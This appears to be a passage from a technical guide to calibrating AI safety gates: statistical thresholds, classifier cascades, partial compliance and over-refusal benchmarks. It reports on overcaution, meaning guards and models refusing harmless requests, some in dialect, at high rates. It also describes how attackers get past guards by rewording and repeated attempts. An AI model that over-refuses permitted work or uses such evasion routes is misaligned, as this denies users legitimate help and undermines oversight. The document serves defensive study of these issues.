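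If the threshold is set so that ten of 10,000 allowed exchanges score above it, the true rate will exceed the budget about half the time, even when the classifier has not trained on those exchanges. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) shows this by simulating 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each and setting a threshold on each with a limit of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true error rate below the limit, because a sample can contain unusually low scores by luck.

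Their remedy is a slightly stricter threshold. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and place the threshold at the k-th. The chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit α is then at most

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The operator picks the smallest k that brings this below a tolerance δ, such as 5%. For a budget of 0.1% and 10,000 allowed exchanges, that leaves four exchanges above the threshold instead of ten. With 100,000 exchanges it leaves 83 instead of 100, so a larger sample wastes less of the budget.

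The method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) examples, where α is the limit and δ is the tolerance. If both are 5%, it needs 59 examples. If the limit is 0.1% and the tolerance stays at 5%, it needs 2,995. Most operators can collect enough because allowed exchanges are plentiful, provided that someone checks the labels. Operators also need a classifier that gives distinct scores near the threshold, which the reasoning guard that Na tested did not do.

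A limit on false refusals is easy to explain and protects ordinary users, but it doesn't account for harm. A gate that meets a 0.1% limit could catch 95% of violations or only 30%.

An operator who keeps adjusting the threshold to meet a cap on the flag rate can also miss most violations when they surge. Suppose violations jump from 100 to 10,000 in a million exchanges during an organized campaign. A gate that may block only 0.1% of traffic can stop at most 1,000 exchanges, so at least 9,000 violations get through. A threshold that the operator sets once on a sample, as Cunningham and colleagues did with WildChat, can block more when violations increase.

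### A minimum catch rate

For grave harms, an operator may prefer to limit missed violations. Tong and colleagues apply their method to a similar problem, predicting the start of state-led mass killings. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations preceded one. Tong and colleagues suggest that political scientists who will accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases might reasonably use the best of three classifiers and limit missed killings to 20%, at 90% confidence.

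Finding enough violations is difficult. An operator needs at least 59 labelled violations to promise a 95% catch rate with 95% confidence, and with only 59 the gate must block every one. A 99% catch rate takes 299. If one exchange in 10,000 is a violation, reviewers would have to search about three million exchanges to find 299. Developers therefore tend to use benchmark or synthetic attacks, and the promise then covers only attacks of that kind.

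Some guards return a verdict without a score, so there is no threshold to set. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) changes the guard's written instructions instead. The simpler of its two methods generates 20 versions and tests each on labelled attacks that weren't used to write it. It calculates an upper bound on the share of attacks each version misses and keeps those whose bound is below the operator's limit. Of these, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless inputs. Testing 20 versions makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the method allows each version only a twentieth of the total acceptable chance of this happening. The second method, CRISP, uses the test results to guide further rewriting, but limits how much the rewriting process can learn from them so that the guarantee still holds.

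In one test, the guards had to detect instructions an attacker had hidden in a document. With a small OpenAI model as the guard, CRISP let through 86% of harmless inputs when the limit on missed attacks was 30%, and 58% when the limit was 10%. With a newer small model, it let through 78% at the 10% limit. Every version that passed certification stayed within its limit on new test data.

The main objection to a minimum catch rate is that it puts no limit on false refusals. Here, the gate blocked 42% of harmless inputs to meet the minimum. The caution built into the guarantee caused some of these false refusals, since the guard missed only 2% of attacks when the limit allowed 10%. More labelled attacks could make the bound tighter.

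### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a simpler way to enforce a limit, with a weaker promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting at which

(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled examples, B is the largest possible loss and α is the limit. For missed violations, the loss is 1 when a violation gets through and 0 when the gate blocks it, so the condition becomes (misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α. With 199 labelled violations and a limit of 5%, the gate may miss nine.

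Missing nine of the 199 violations puts the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If a new violation comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order. It gets through only if it lands in one of the ten lowest places, a chance of 10 in 200, or 5%. This holds however poor the classifier is, though a poor one will need a low threshold and make many false refusals.

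The 5% limit holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The method needs only 19 violations for this limit, compared with 59 for the method of Tong and colleagues. But with 19, there is a 38% chance that the resulting threshold lets through more than 5% of future violations. An operator who has only one calibration set and worries that a single missed violation could be catastrophic has good reason to collect 40 more for the stronger guarantee.

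Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must therefore have exceeded the limit, even though the average did not.

The original method also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. A loss that counts only missed violations meets this condition, but one that combines them with false refusals does not, because lowering the threshold adds false refusals. The original guarantee can fail badly for such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to them and to procedures that set several parameters at once.

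All of this assumes that future violations resemble the calibration data. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which uses conformal methods to bound the risk of unsafe output from language models, relies on the same assumption. It is fairly safe for allowed traffic, at least for a while, because most users have no interest in how the gate works. But people who want forbidden help change their wording when they learn what gets through. Suppose a gate misses 5% of violations, and then half of the violators switch to a style of request that it misses 40% of the time. The overall miss rate rises to 22.5%, and the original calculation cannot detect the change.

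Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends checking again whenever the data shift. The paper also recommends first checking whether the target is achievable. If a system gives wrong answers 10% of the time and the limit is 5% of the answers it gives, it must withhold at least 5.3% of its answers, even if it can identify exactly which ones are wrong. Real scores identify wrong answers less accurately, so the system will have to withhold more.

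### People who try again

These rules treat each exchange separately, but someone the gate blocks can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, more than half of persistent users would succeed within 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a guard that detects a request in one wording will often detect it in another.

Jawad and colleagues tested this by allowing up to 100 attempts per attack. With instructions from two ordinary optimization methods, the guard let through 80% of attacks, in one case within 40 attempts. With CRISP's instructions for the 10% limit, it let through no more than 7% after 100 attempts. This is encouraging, but the same instructions blocked 42% of harmless inputs, and the formal guarantee does not cover repeated attempts.

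An operator could lower the threshold for anyone the gate has just blocked. In the million-exchange example, 95 of the 1,095 blocked exchanges were violations. If each blocked exchange came from a different person, the base rate among those people is 8.7%, compared with 0.01% among users in general. Putting 8.7% into Elkan's correction, with the same cost ratio of 999 to 1, lowers the raw threshold from 0.909 to about 0.01. The gate would then block almost any further question those people asked on a sensitive subject.

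That overstates the case for strictness, because whatever confused the classifier about a harmless request will probably confuse it again when the user rewords it, so the second score is not new evidence. The other 1,000 people asked for something allowed and also have reason to try again, as Anthropic's help page suggests. A stricter threshold after a block would fall mostly on people who have already been wrongly refused once.

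Even a low false refusal rate adds up for harmless users who send many requests. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 allowed requests has a 63% chance of at least one false refusal, if the errors are independent. An operator who wants to limit how many customers are ever wrongly refused therefore needs a much lower rate per request.

### Separate thresholds by category

Using a single threshold also means treating every violation as equally harmful. A gate can meet a limit on the overall miss rate and still miss the most harmful violations. If 50 of 1,000 labelled violations concern biological weapons and the rest are insults, a gate that misses all 50 but catches every insult still has a 95% catch rate.

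The cost rule gives each category its own threshold. In this invented example, the classifier scores each category separately and was trained on balanced data for each one.

| Category | Cost of a missed violation, in false refusals | Base rate | Threshold on p | Raw threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.09 |
| Breaking into computers | 999 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.91 |
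| Harassment | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

The gate should have a very low threshold for blocking biology questions. The raw thresholds for break-ins and harassment are almost the same, because a missed break-in does 111 times as much harm as missed harassment but harassment is 100 times as common. An operator who considered only severity would mistakenly set these two far apart. Separate thresholds can help even where missed requests are equally harmful, since a classifier may be overconfident about one subject and accurate about another.

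Tong and colleagues suggest how to extend their method to classes of different severity, such as a dangerous cancer, a milder one and a benign tumour. *HNPclassifier* (2026) describes software for this approach. Each serious class has its own limit on how often the system may mistake it for something milder, and its own tolerance for exceeding that limit. The software sets the thresholds in sequence, accounting for earlier ones so that later ones aren't needlessly strict. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies conformal risk control by role to the actions AI agents take with software tools.

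Setting a separate threshold for each category takes more labelled data. If each of ten categories has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit on missed violations, the chance that at least one does could be 40%. The operator can keep the overall chance to 5% by allowing each category 0.5%. If the limit is 5% of violations missed, each category then needs at least 104 labelled violations instead of 59, and the most serious categories are likely to have the fewest real examples. False refusals also add up, so ten categories that each wrongly refuse 0.1% of allowed exchanges could together block 1% of them.

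Some exchanges fall between categories. In the table's terms, take a question with a probability of 0.0000005 of seeking a biological weapon and 0.0006 of seeking a way into someone's computer. Neither reaches its threshold, so the gate would answer. But the expected cost of answering is 0.5 + 0.6, or 1.1 false refusals, and blocking costs only 1. The full rule adds the categories together and blocks when

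Σ (p_c × C_c) > (1 − Σ p_c) × C_false

where p_c is the probability of a violation in category c, C_c is its cost, and each exchange breaks at most one category's rule. This also makes it less useful to disguise a dangerous request as a milder one, because suspicion in one category still counts when another is more likely.

The sum is only as accurate as the probabilities in it, and few operators can estimate a probability as small as one in a million. A practical compromise is to set separate thresholds for the few categories where a missed violation would be far worse, and to use one threshold for the rest, where there are enough labelled violations to check the result.

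## Choosing what happens when the score is high

Refusing is the most drastic way a gate can respond to a suspicious exchange. The gate can also run a second check, show a warning or leave out the dangerous details. These actions disrupt a harmless user less than a refusal does, so an operator can often use them at lower scores.

### How the action changes the threshold

Let c be what an action costs a harmless user, measured in false refusals, and e the share of a violation's harm that it prevents. Acting is better than answering in full when

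p × e × C_missed > (1 − p) × c

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + e × C_missed)

When a refusal always works, c and e are both 1, and this reduces to the cost rule. If a missed violation is as bad as 999 false refusals, the threshold is 0.001.

The assistant may also be able to give a general answer that leaves out the actionable details. In this invented example, that answer is 0.3 times as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, and it prevents 80% of the harm. It is better than a full answer above 0.3 / (0.3 + 799.2), or about 0.0004. Refusing would prevent the other 20% of the harm but be worse for a harmless user by a further 0.7, so it is worthwhile only above 0.7 / (0.7 + 199.8), or about 0.0035. The operator should have the assistant answer in full below 0.0004, refuse above 0.0035 and give the general answer in between. Adding the general answer more than triples the threshold for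 refusal.

A mild action still has to prevent some harm. Asking people why they want to know might burden legitimate users a tenth as much as a refusal would, but if nine in ten violators lie, it also prevents only a tenth of the harm. The threshold for asking is then 0.001, the same as for refusing.

The table lists the main actions, roughly from the cheapest for a harmless user to the most expensive.

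| Action | What a harmless user loses | How a violation can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Second automatic check | Usually a short delay | The second classifier misses it too |
| Human review | Time and some privacy | The reviewer misjudges it |
| Clarifying question | One more message | The user lies about the purpose |
| Partial compliance | The actionable details | The general answer is useful enough |
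| Fallback | The stronger model's better answer | The weaker model knows enough |
| Refusal | The whole answer | The user rewords the request |

The order can change from case to case. A review that takes a day may be worse for the user than a partial answer now. Anthropic chose fallback for biology questions on Claude Fable 5, which makes almost no difference to a pupil but could deprive a researcher of the only useful answer.

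### One score with two thresholds

In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) worked out thresholds for two different actions from one score. They studied an assistant that answers questions about patients' records at an academic medical center. Staff could mark each answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The team used these marks to train a model that predicted whether the user would reject an answer before the assistant gave it. The predictor used the question, the user's job and department, and which language model would answer.

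They tested the predictions on 427 answers from the following months, 168 of which users had rejected. Their threshold for withholding an answer altogether, 0.833, would have blocked 25 answers, 22 of which users had rejected. This would have caught only 13% of all rejected answers, but it would have blocked only three accepted ones.

Unell and colleagues used a threshold of 0.102 for a warning or an extra check. This flagged 167 of the 168 rejected answers, but also 248 of the 259 that users had accepted. They consider these false alarms acceptable because an unnecessary warning does the user little harm. But the system would have put a warning on 97% of answers, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. Running an extra check on 97% of answers would also save almost nothing compared with checking them all.

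A threshold of 0.206 looks more sensible. It flagged 158 rejected answers and 188 accepted ones. Lowering it to 0.102 catches nine more rejected answers but adds 60 false alarms, or about seven for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the action taken when an answer is flagged. The team calculated these results without showing anyone a warning.

The score predicts user dissatisfaction rather than rule-breaking. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40, perhaps because physicians expected more detail. A refusal gate trained on these ratings could treat people differently depending on their job. Users rated only 1.6% of interactions, and the users who gave ratings may not be typical.

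Rejections were also common, at 39% of the rated test answers. A gate with the same catch rate and false refusal rate as the 0.833 threshold would make nearly 900 false refusals for each violation it stopped if only one exchange in 10,000 broke the rule. When violations are rare, a single classifier of this quality is not enough to justify refusals unless missing a violation would be extremely harmful. It might still be good enough for selecting exchanges to check more closely.

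### Escalating to a second classifier

In a cascade, the first classifier uses little compute and can be allowed many false alarms, because they only trigger a second check. Anthropic's first gates, in 2025, had no second check, so either of their two classifiers could stop an exchange by itself. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic compares the newer cascade design to an employee who passes a difficult request to a manager instead of turning the customer away.

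In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, a linear probe reads the assistant's activations throughout every exchange. When its score passes a first threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange as well. The system then combines the log-odds from both:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives the pupil's question about mustard gas log-odds of +2 (a score of 0.88), and the classifier gives it −4 (a score of 0.02). The combined log-odds are 1.10 − 1.80 = −0.70 (a score of 0.33). With a threshold of 0.80, the probe alone would have blocked the question, but the cascade allows an answer.

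The final score still includes the probe's score because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the classifier. On recorded attacks, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it used less compute. The team chose the weights for this comparison on the same attacks it used to measure the result, which probably makes every combination look slightly better than it is.

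The final system then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month, starting December 1, 2025. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means the system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Out of 10,000 queries, about 550 would get a second check and five would be refused. Using the probe's threshold for refusals would have led to about 110 times as many.

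A cascade can't recover violations that its first stage misses. If the first stage catches 95% of violations and the second confirms 90% of those, the whole system catches 85.5%. The first threshold therefore has to be low.

### Two thresholds from two kinds of data

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of an earlier cascade, made of two separate classifiers, in a way that fits the different harm false alarms do at each stage. For the first classifier, they picked a threshold that flagged the vast majority of recorded attacks, which limited missed violations at the stage where false alarms did little harm. For the second, they picked the threshold at which the classifier, working alone, flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations from WildChat. This limited refusals at the stage where false alarms did more harm.

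To calibrate to a flag rate of 0.1% on 100,000 conversations, the operator sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the 100th highest. Nobody has to label the conversations, because the flag rate includes both correct and mistaken flags. Comparing how many attacks two classifiers stop is also fairer when both have the same flag rate on the same conversations.

The rate on live traffic can be quite different, since people may ask about other things. It should also be lower in the second stage of a cascade, because the classifier can refuse only what the first stage has passed on. The table compares the four systems in the paper. It gives computation relative to the older pair of classifiers, and counts a weakness as serious if it produced harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

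| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower cost. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first cost about a third as much per input as the second, but it read all traffic while the second read only about 10%. The first therefore accounted for about 77% of the total cost, and replacing it with a probe removed most of the expense.

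The evidence that the final system is also harder to attack is weak. Paid attackers found five serious weaknesses in the two-classifier cascade over 569,000 attempts and one in the final system over 198,000. Even if the two systems were equally strong, attackers would have found one or none in the final system about half the time. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, and the attackers' payment terms changed over time, so small differences in the table mean little. The counts also leave out general methods of getting past the two-classifier cascade that experts found outside the paid programme.

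### Which verdicts need a second check

Many operators buy a guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so they have no score for deciding which cases to escalate. In the Microsoft study *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained a separate model that takes the message and the guard's verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. An operator could accept the verdicts with high estimates and send the rest to a stronger classifier.

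They tried this on three guards and 13 public datasets, each time training on 12 datasets and testing on the one left out. The guards got 33% to 44% of their verdicts wrong. Using the best model for each guard, an operator who kept only the verdicts with the highest estimates could keep 24% to 36% of all verdicts, with at most 10% of those wrong. Raising that limit to 15% let the operator keep 37.5% to 52%.

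At the 10% limit, about two-thirds or more of the guard's verdicts would need a second check, compared with 5.5% of traffic in Anthropic's system. Anthropic's figure comes from ordinary traffic, while these datasets contain many attacks, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better. The 10% limit also counts a missed violation and a false refusal as the same error, so the accepted verdicts could still include serious mistakes.

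The estimates ranked verdicts well but were unreliable as probabilities. On unfamiliar data, their average calibration error was never below 20 percentage points, so an operator who accepted every verdict with an estimate above 0.90 could not expect nine in ten to be correct. Faulkner and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold from observed error rates instead, but that requires labelled examples from the traffic in question, which their intended users lack. For their results at 10% and 15%, Faulkner and colleagues also chose the thresholds after the correct labels were known.

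Labels are lacking because some companies promise their customers that no person will read their messages, which also rules out human review. A few customers also forbid other models from reading the text. For these customers, the team tested a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each message, but with it the operator could keep only 14% of one guard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other two's at the 10% limit.

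### When "review" means refusal

Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, built a guard for Bangla, which people write in its own script, in Roman letters or mixed with English. The guard gives each prompt three probabilities, for unsafe, safe, and sensitive but allowed. It refuses if the unsafe probability is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it calculates its uncertainty, 1 minus the largest of the three probabilities, and sends the prompt to "review" if the uncertainty is at least 0.45. It allows all other prompts.

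Sending uncertain cases to review is a good idea, but this measure of uncertainty can pick the wrong ones. Suppose a question about grief gets 0.02 for unsafe, 0.50 for safe and 0.48 for sensitive but allowed. The uncertainty is 0.50, so the rule sends the question to review, although the guard gives it a 98% chance of being allowed. The uncertainty is almost entirely about which kind of allowed question it is. Basing both thresholds on the probability that the question is unsafe, as in Chow's rule, would avoid this.

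In the tests, nobody reviewed the prompts marked for review. These prompts never reached the assistant, and the user got a fixed refusal or a request for clarification. For a harmless user that is close to a refusal, so the threshold for review should have been close to the threshold for refusal. With the guard in place, the four assistants tested refused or redirected 39% to 44% of allowed prompts. They did so for 61% to 73% of allowed prompts in regional dialect, though the samples were small. Hassan and Hossain think the guard treats dialect and informal spelling as a sign of uncertainty.

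The guard did stop most unsafe prompts, cutting the share that Claude Opus 4.8 answered from 93.8% to 6.3%. The 93.8% figure is probably too high, because the scoring program looked for standard refusal phrases and the test cut Claude's replies off at 128 tokens, perhaps sometimes before such a phrase appeared. Sending doubtful prompts to a real second check could have kept much of the protection and let through many of the allowed requests that the guard blocked.

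### OpenAI's case for judging the answer

Partial compliance changes the assistant's answer, whereas the actions described so far only release it or hold it back. OpenAI made the main argument for partial compliance in August 2025, when it described the safe-completion training behind GPT-5. A model trained to refuse bad requests has to infer the user's intent, and the wording of a request is a poor guide to that. OpenAI's older model o3 answered the technical request about fireworks but refused a blunter request for the same information. OpenAI argues that training should focus on what the answer would let someone do.

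The training first shows the model examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. The model then practises on many prompts. Two other models score each response from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the reward is

r = h × s

A detailed recipe for a weapon might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that points to safe alternatives could get 0.6. The reward therefore favors offering whatever help is possible, even when the model may not do what the user asked.

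Multiplying the scores can also favor a very helpful response that breaks the rules slightly. With s = 0.7 and h = 0.95, such a response earns 0.67, which is more than the fully safe answer earns. Training pushes the model to stay within the rules only if the safety score falls steeply enough at the boundary.

At the same time, OpenAI changed the test in its rule on illegal activity from whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier. As a result, the model may now describe common methods of car theft in broad terms. Obvious intent still matters, so if users say they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information.

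### The experiments and their limits

OpenAI compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways, so the first pair gives better evidence about the method.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. The helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests rose by over one point on a four-point scale, mainly because the model replaced bare refusals with warnings and alternatives. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

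Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This lowers C_missed in the cost rule, because the average missed violation does less damage.

The automatic safety grader applied OpenAI's own rules, which had just changed to allow general guidance, so a model trained to give such guidance would do well. OpenAI partly addressed this by asking outside reviewers, who weren't shown the rules, to compare responses to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%. However, they were judging replies to other people's requests, and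 people who have just been denied details they wanted may be less satisfied.

The controlled model also got slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though OpenAI thinks the extra failures were mostly minor. An operator would most want a plain refusal for these requests.

### Later evidence on partial answers

General answers may be less safe than OpenAI assumes. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each asking for help with the same task in harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions. They gave these to 20 models and sorted the replies to the ambiguous versions by type. An automatic grader judged 58% of the general answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct, unrestricted ones. General answers that left out the steps often still included the mechanism or the weak point that someone could exploit.

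Replies that turned the request into a safer one and answered that in detail were unsafe only 19% of the time. If someone asks how thieves get into cars, a general answer would outline the usual methods, while a reply of this safer kind would give specific steps for protecting a car. More than half of the replies to ambiguous prompts already redirected the request in this way.

Models may have given general answers mostly to the prompts that were hardest to answer safely, so the comparison does not prove that changing the task would make every answer safer. The result also depends on the safety standard, since OpenAI's rules expressly allow an outline of car theft methods that another grader might call unsafe. On ambiguous prompts, the grader's harm scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the humans differed from one another by 0.56. Still, the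 gap between 58% and 19% is large enough that an operator should not assume an answer is safe just because it lacks instructions.

Judging the answer has not stopped results from depending on wording either. Uppaal and colleagues gave the models each ambiguous request in five different wordings. On average, all five replies were safe for 53% of requests and all five were unsafe for 21%. For the remaining 25%, changing the wording changed whether the reply was safe.

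A model may give a partial answer for reasons other than caution. *RefusalBench* (2026) examined a group of models that refused fewer than half of a set of biology prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, but often gave partial answers. Only 175 of the group's 540 partial answers, or 32%, were labeled as partial for safety reasons. An operator who counted all 540 as successful partial compliance would overestimate how often the models were being cautious.

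GPT-5.4, a successor to the first model with safe-completion training, had the best overall balance of safety and helpfulness among the 20 models Uppaal and colleagues tested. It still gave unsafe answers to some ambiguous prompts, even though it often chose a limited answer or a refusal when the team showed it those prompts again and asked only what kind of response would be appropriate. An operator who relies on partial compliance therefore has good reason to also run a classifier on the finished answer, and to refuse if the answer contains details it was supposed to leave out.

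## Measuring false refusals and missed violations

An operator can test a gate in four steps. The operator first runs it on labelled exchanges that its classifier wasn't trained on, then on harmless requests that look dangerous. Next, the gate scores real traffic without blocking anything. Finally, reviewers read samples from both sides of the threshold. The first two steps take little effort and can expose a bad gate early, but a gate that passes them may still fail on the requests people actually send.

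### A held-out test set

The test exchanges have to differ from the ones the gate was trained on by more than wording. If a language model wrote ten versions of one request and nine are in the training set, the tenth is a poor test. The operator also shouldn't use the test set to choose the threshold, because the threshold would then suit the quirks of those exchanges.

Suppose a gate blocks all 300 violations in a test set. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this happening is

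(1 − m)^300

If a gate catches all 300 violations in a test, the result rules out miss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, because a gate with a miss rate of 0.99% would have only a 5% chance of a perfect result. A gate that misses one violation in 150 would still have a 13% chance. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of violations tested gives the approximate upper limit on the miss rate. A single miss in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

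The formula assumes 300 separate tests. If the set is 30 requests, each worded ten ways, and the gate treats every wording of a request alike, there are only 30 separate tests and the limit is about 9.5%. In either case, the limit applies only to violations like those in the set.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Most harmless requests are easy to recognize, so a random sample of them would include few that an assistant is likely to refuse by mistake. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, and 200 unsafe questions as contrasts. For example, a question about killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, has a counterpart about killing a person.

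With its original standing instructions, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 21.6% in part. Without those instructions, it refused 14% outright. GPT-4 refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. A small model from Mistral refused only 0.8%, which would have ranked it first on a test with only safe questions, but it also answered even the most unsafe questions.

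Within a year, good models could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harder ones. A language model wrote harmful prompts and turned each into five harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts checks for models that answer everything.

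Across 32 models, the rank correlation between how often a model refused harmful prompts and how often it refused harmless ones was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Cui and colleagues conclude that most models become safer by refusing harmless requests more often.

The correlation probably overstates how closely the two go together. The hard set consists of prompts that several leading models had already refused, which inflates the refusal rates, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. It may also contain harmful prompts. They estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote, or 1,440 of the 80,000, could be harmful. Selecting prompts that several models refuse would tend to pick these out. A careful model would then be right to refuse them, but the test would count this as over-refusal.

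A correlation between models also does not limit what a better model can do. The latest version of GPT-3.5 Turbo tested refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts and only 62% of the harmful ones. An early GPT-4 refused about the same share of the harmless prompts but was much safer.

Later results from *RefusalBench* are also evidence against a fixed trade-off. In May 2026, it tested 19 models on 141 protein design prompts that applied the same tasks to ordinary human proteins, proteins from dangerous germs, and the most tightly regulated toxins and pathogens. Grok 4.20 separated the levels of risk best but ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 separated them much less well than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest group. However, this measure rewards models for refusing that group, and some tasks in the group could have legitimate uses, such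 as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin.

### What current models score

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Jordan ran six models from 2025 and 2026 on several of these test sets. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's prompts, so XSTest can still reveal a badly overcautious model but barely distinguishes between good ones. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts.

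On OR-Bench's hard set, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. A tester who discarded the classifier's blocks as technical errors would report a refusal rate of 6.2% instead of 23.6%. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% in 2024. Refusals fell partly because Cui and colleagues had selected prompts that models of that time refused.

Jordan also sent refused prompts four more times. Each model refused between 9 and 144 of them on some attempts but not on others. One run per prompt is therefore enough for an average over thousands of prompts, but not for deciding whether a model refuses a particular request.

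The assistant's standing instructions can affect refusal rates even more. On a subset of RefusalBench's prompts, switching among four versions of these instructions changed the refusal rates of the three non-Anthropic models tested by 27 to 87 percentage points, and those of Anthropic's models by at most 6.7 points. An operator should therefore run the test with its own product's instructions.

### When both requests are about the same subject

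Many XSTest questions resemble harmful requests only in a word or two. A harmless request is harder to tell from a harmful one when both are about the same subject, as with analysing a piece of malware after an attack and adapting it for a new attack. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested linear probes on 70 such pairs.

Schwarz trained a probe on each of five open models, using 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. Schwarz set each probe's threshold at the score that 95 of another 100 harmful requests exceeded, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed for all the main tests.

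| Test | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| New requests from broad test sets | 94.4% to 97.8% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Matched pairs | 94.3% to 100% | 68.6% to 98.6% |

The harmless requests in the first row are XSTest's 250 safe questions. The probe on Llama 3.1 blocked none of them, so we can be 95% confident that its false refusal rate on such questions is below 1.5%. However, it blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the matched pairs. The 1.5% limit was correct, but only for requests like XSTest's.

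The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs. A single threshold still causes errors because scores also vary between pairs. Suppose the harmless and harmful requests score 6 and 7 in one pair, and 8 and 9 in another. A threshold low enough to catch the 7 also blocks the harmless 8. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the others, the average of the miss rate and the false refusal rate was still between 23% and 33%.

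Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same examples, made the opposite error. They blocked at most 21.4% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67.1% of the harmful ones.

Training on matched pairs worked much better, reducing the average error on new pairs to between 3.6% and 11.4% on the three models where Schwarz tried it. Classifiers that saw only the words of the request also ranked the pairs well after this training, so the pairs may contain telltale wording that real requests lack.

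These probes were simple and had little training data. Language models wrote the pairs, and only Schwarz reviewed them. The false refusal rates therefore don't describe any company's gate. But a good score on XSTest doesn't show that a gate will allow a toxicologist's legitimate requests, so the test set needs matched pairs from the subjects the gate restricts.

### Professions and local language

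An average over many fields can hide a complete failure in one of them. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned more than 150 official policies into over 100,000 examples from eight fields, including finance, law and education. They generated a safe example on the same topic for each unsafe one, then tested 19 guards.

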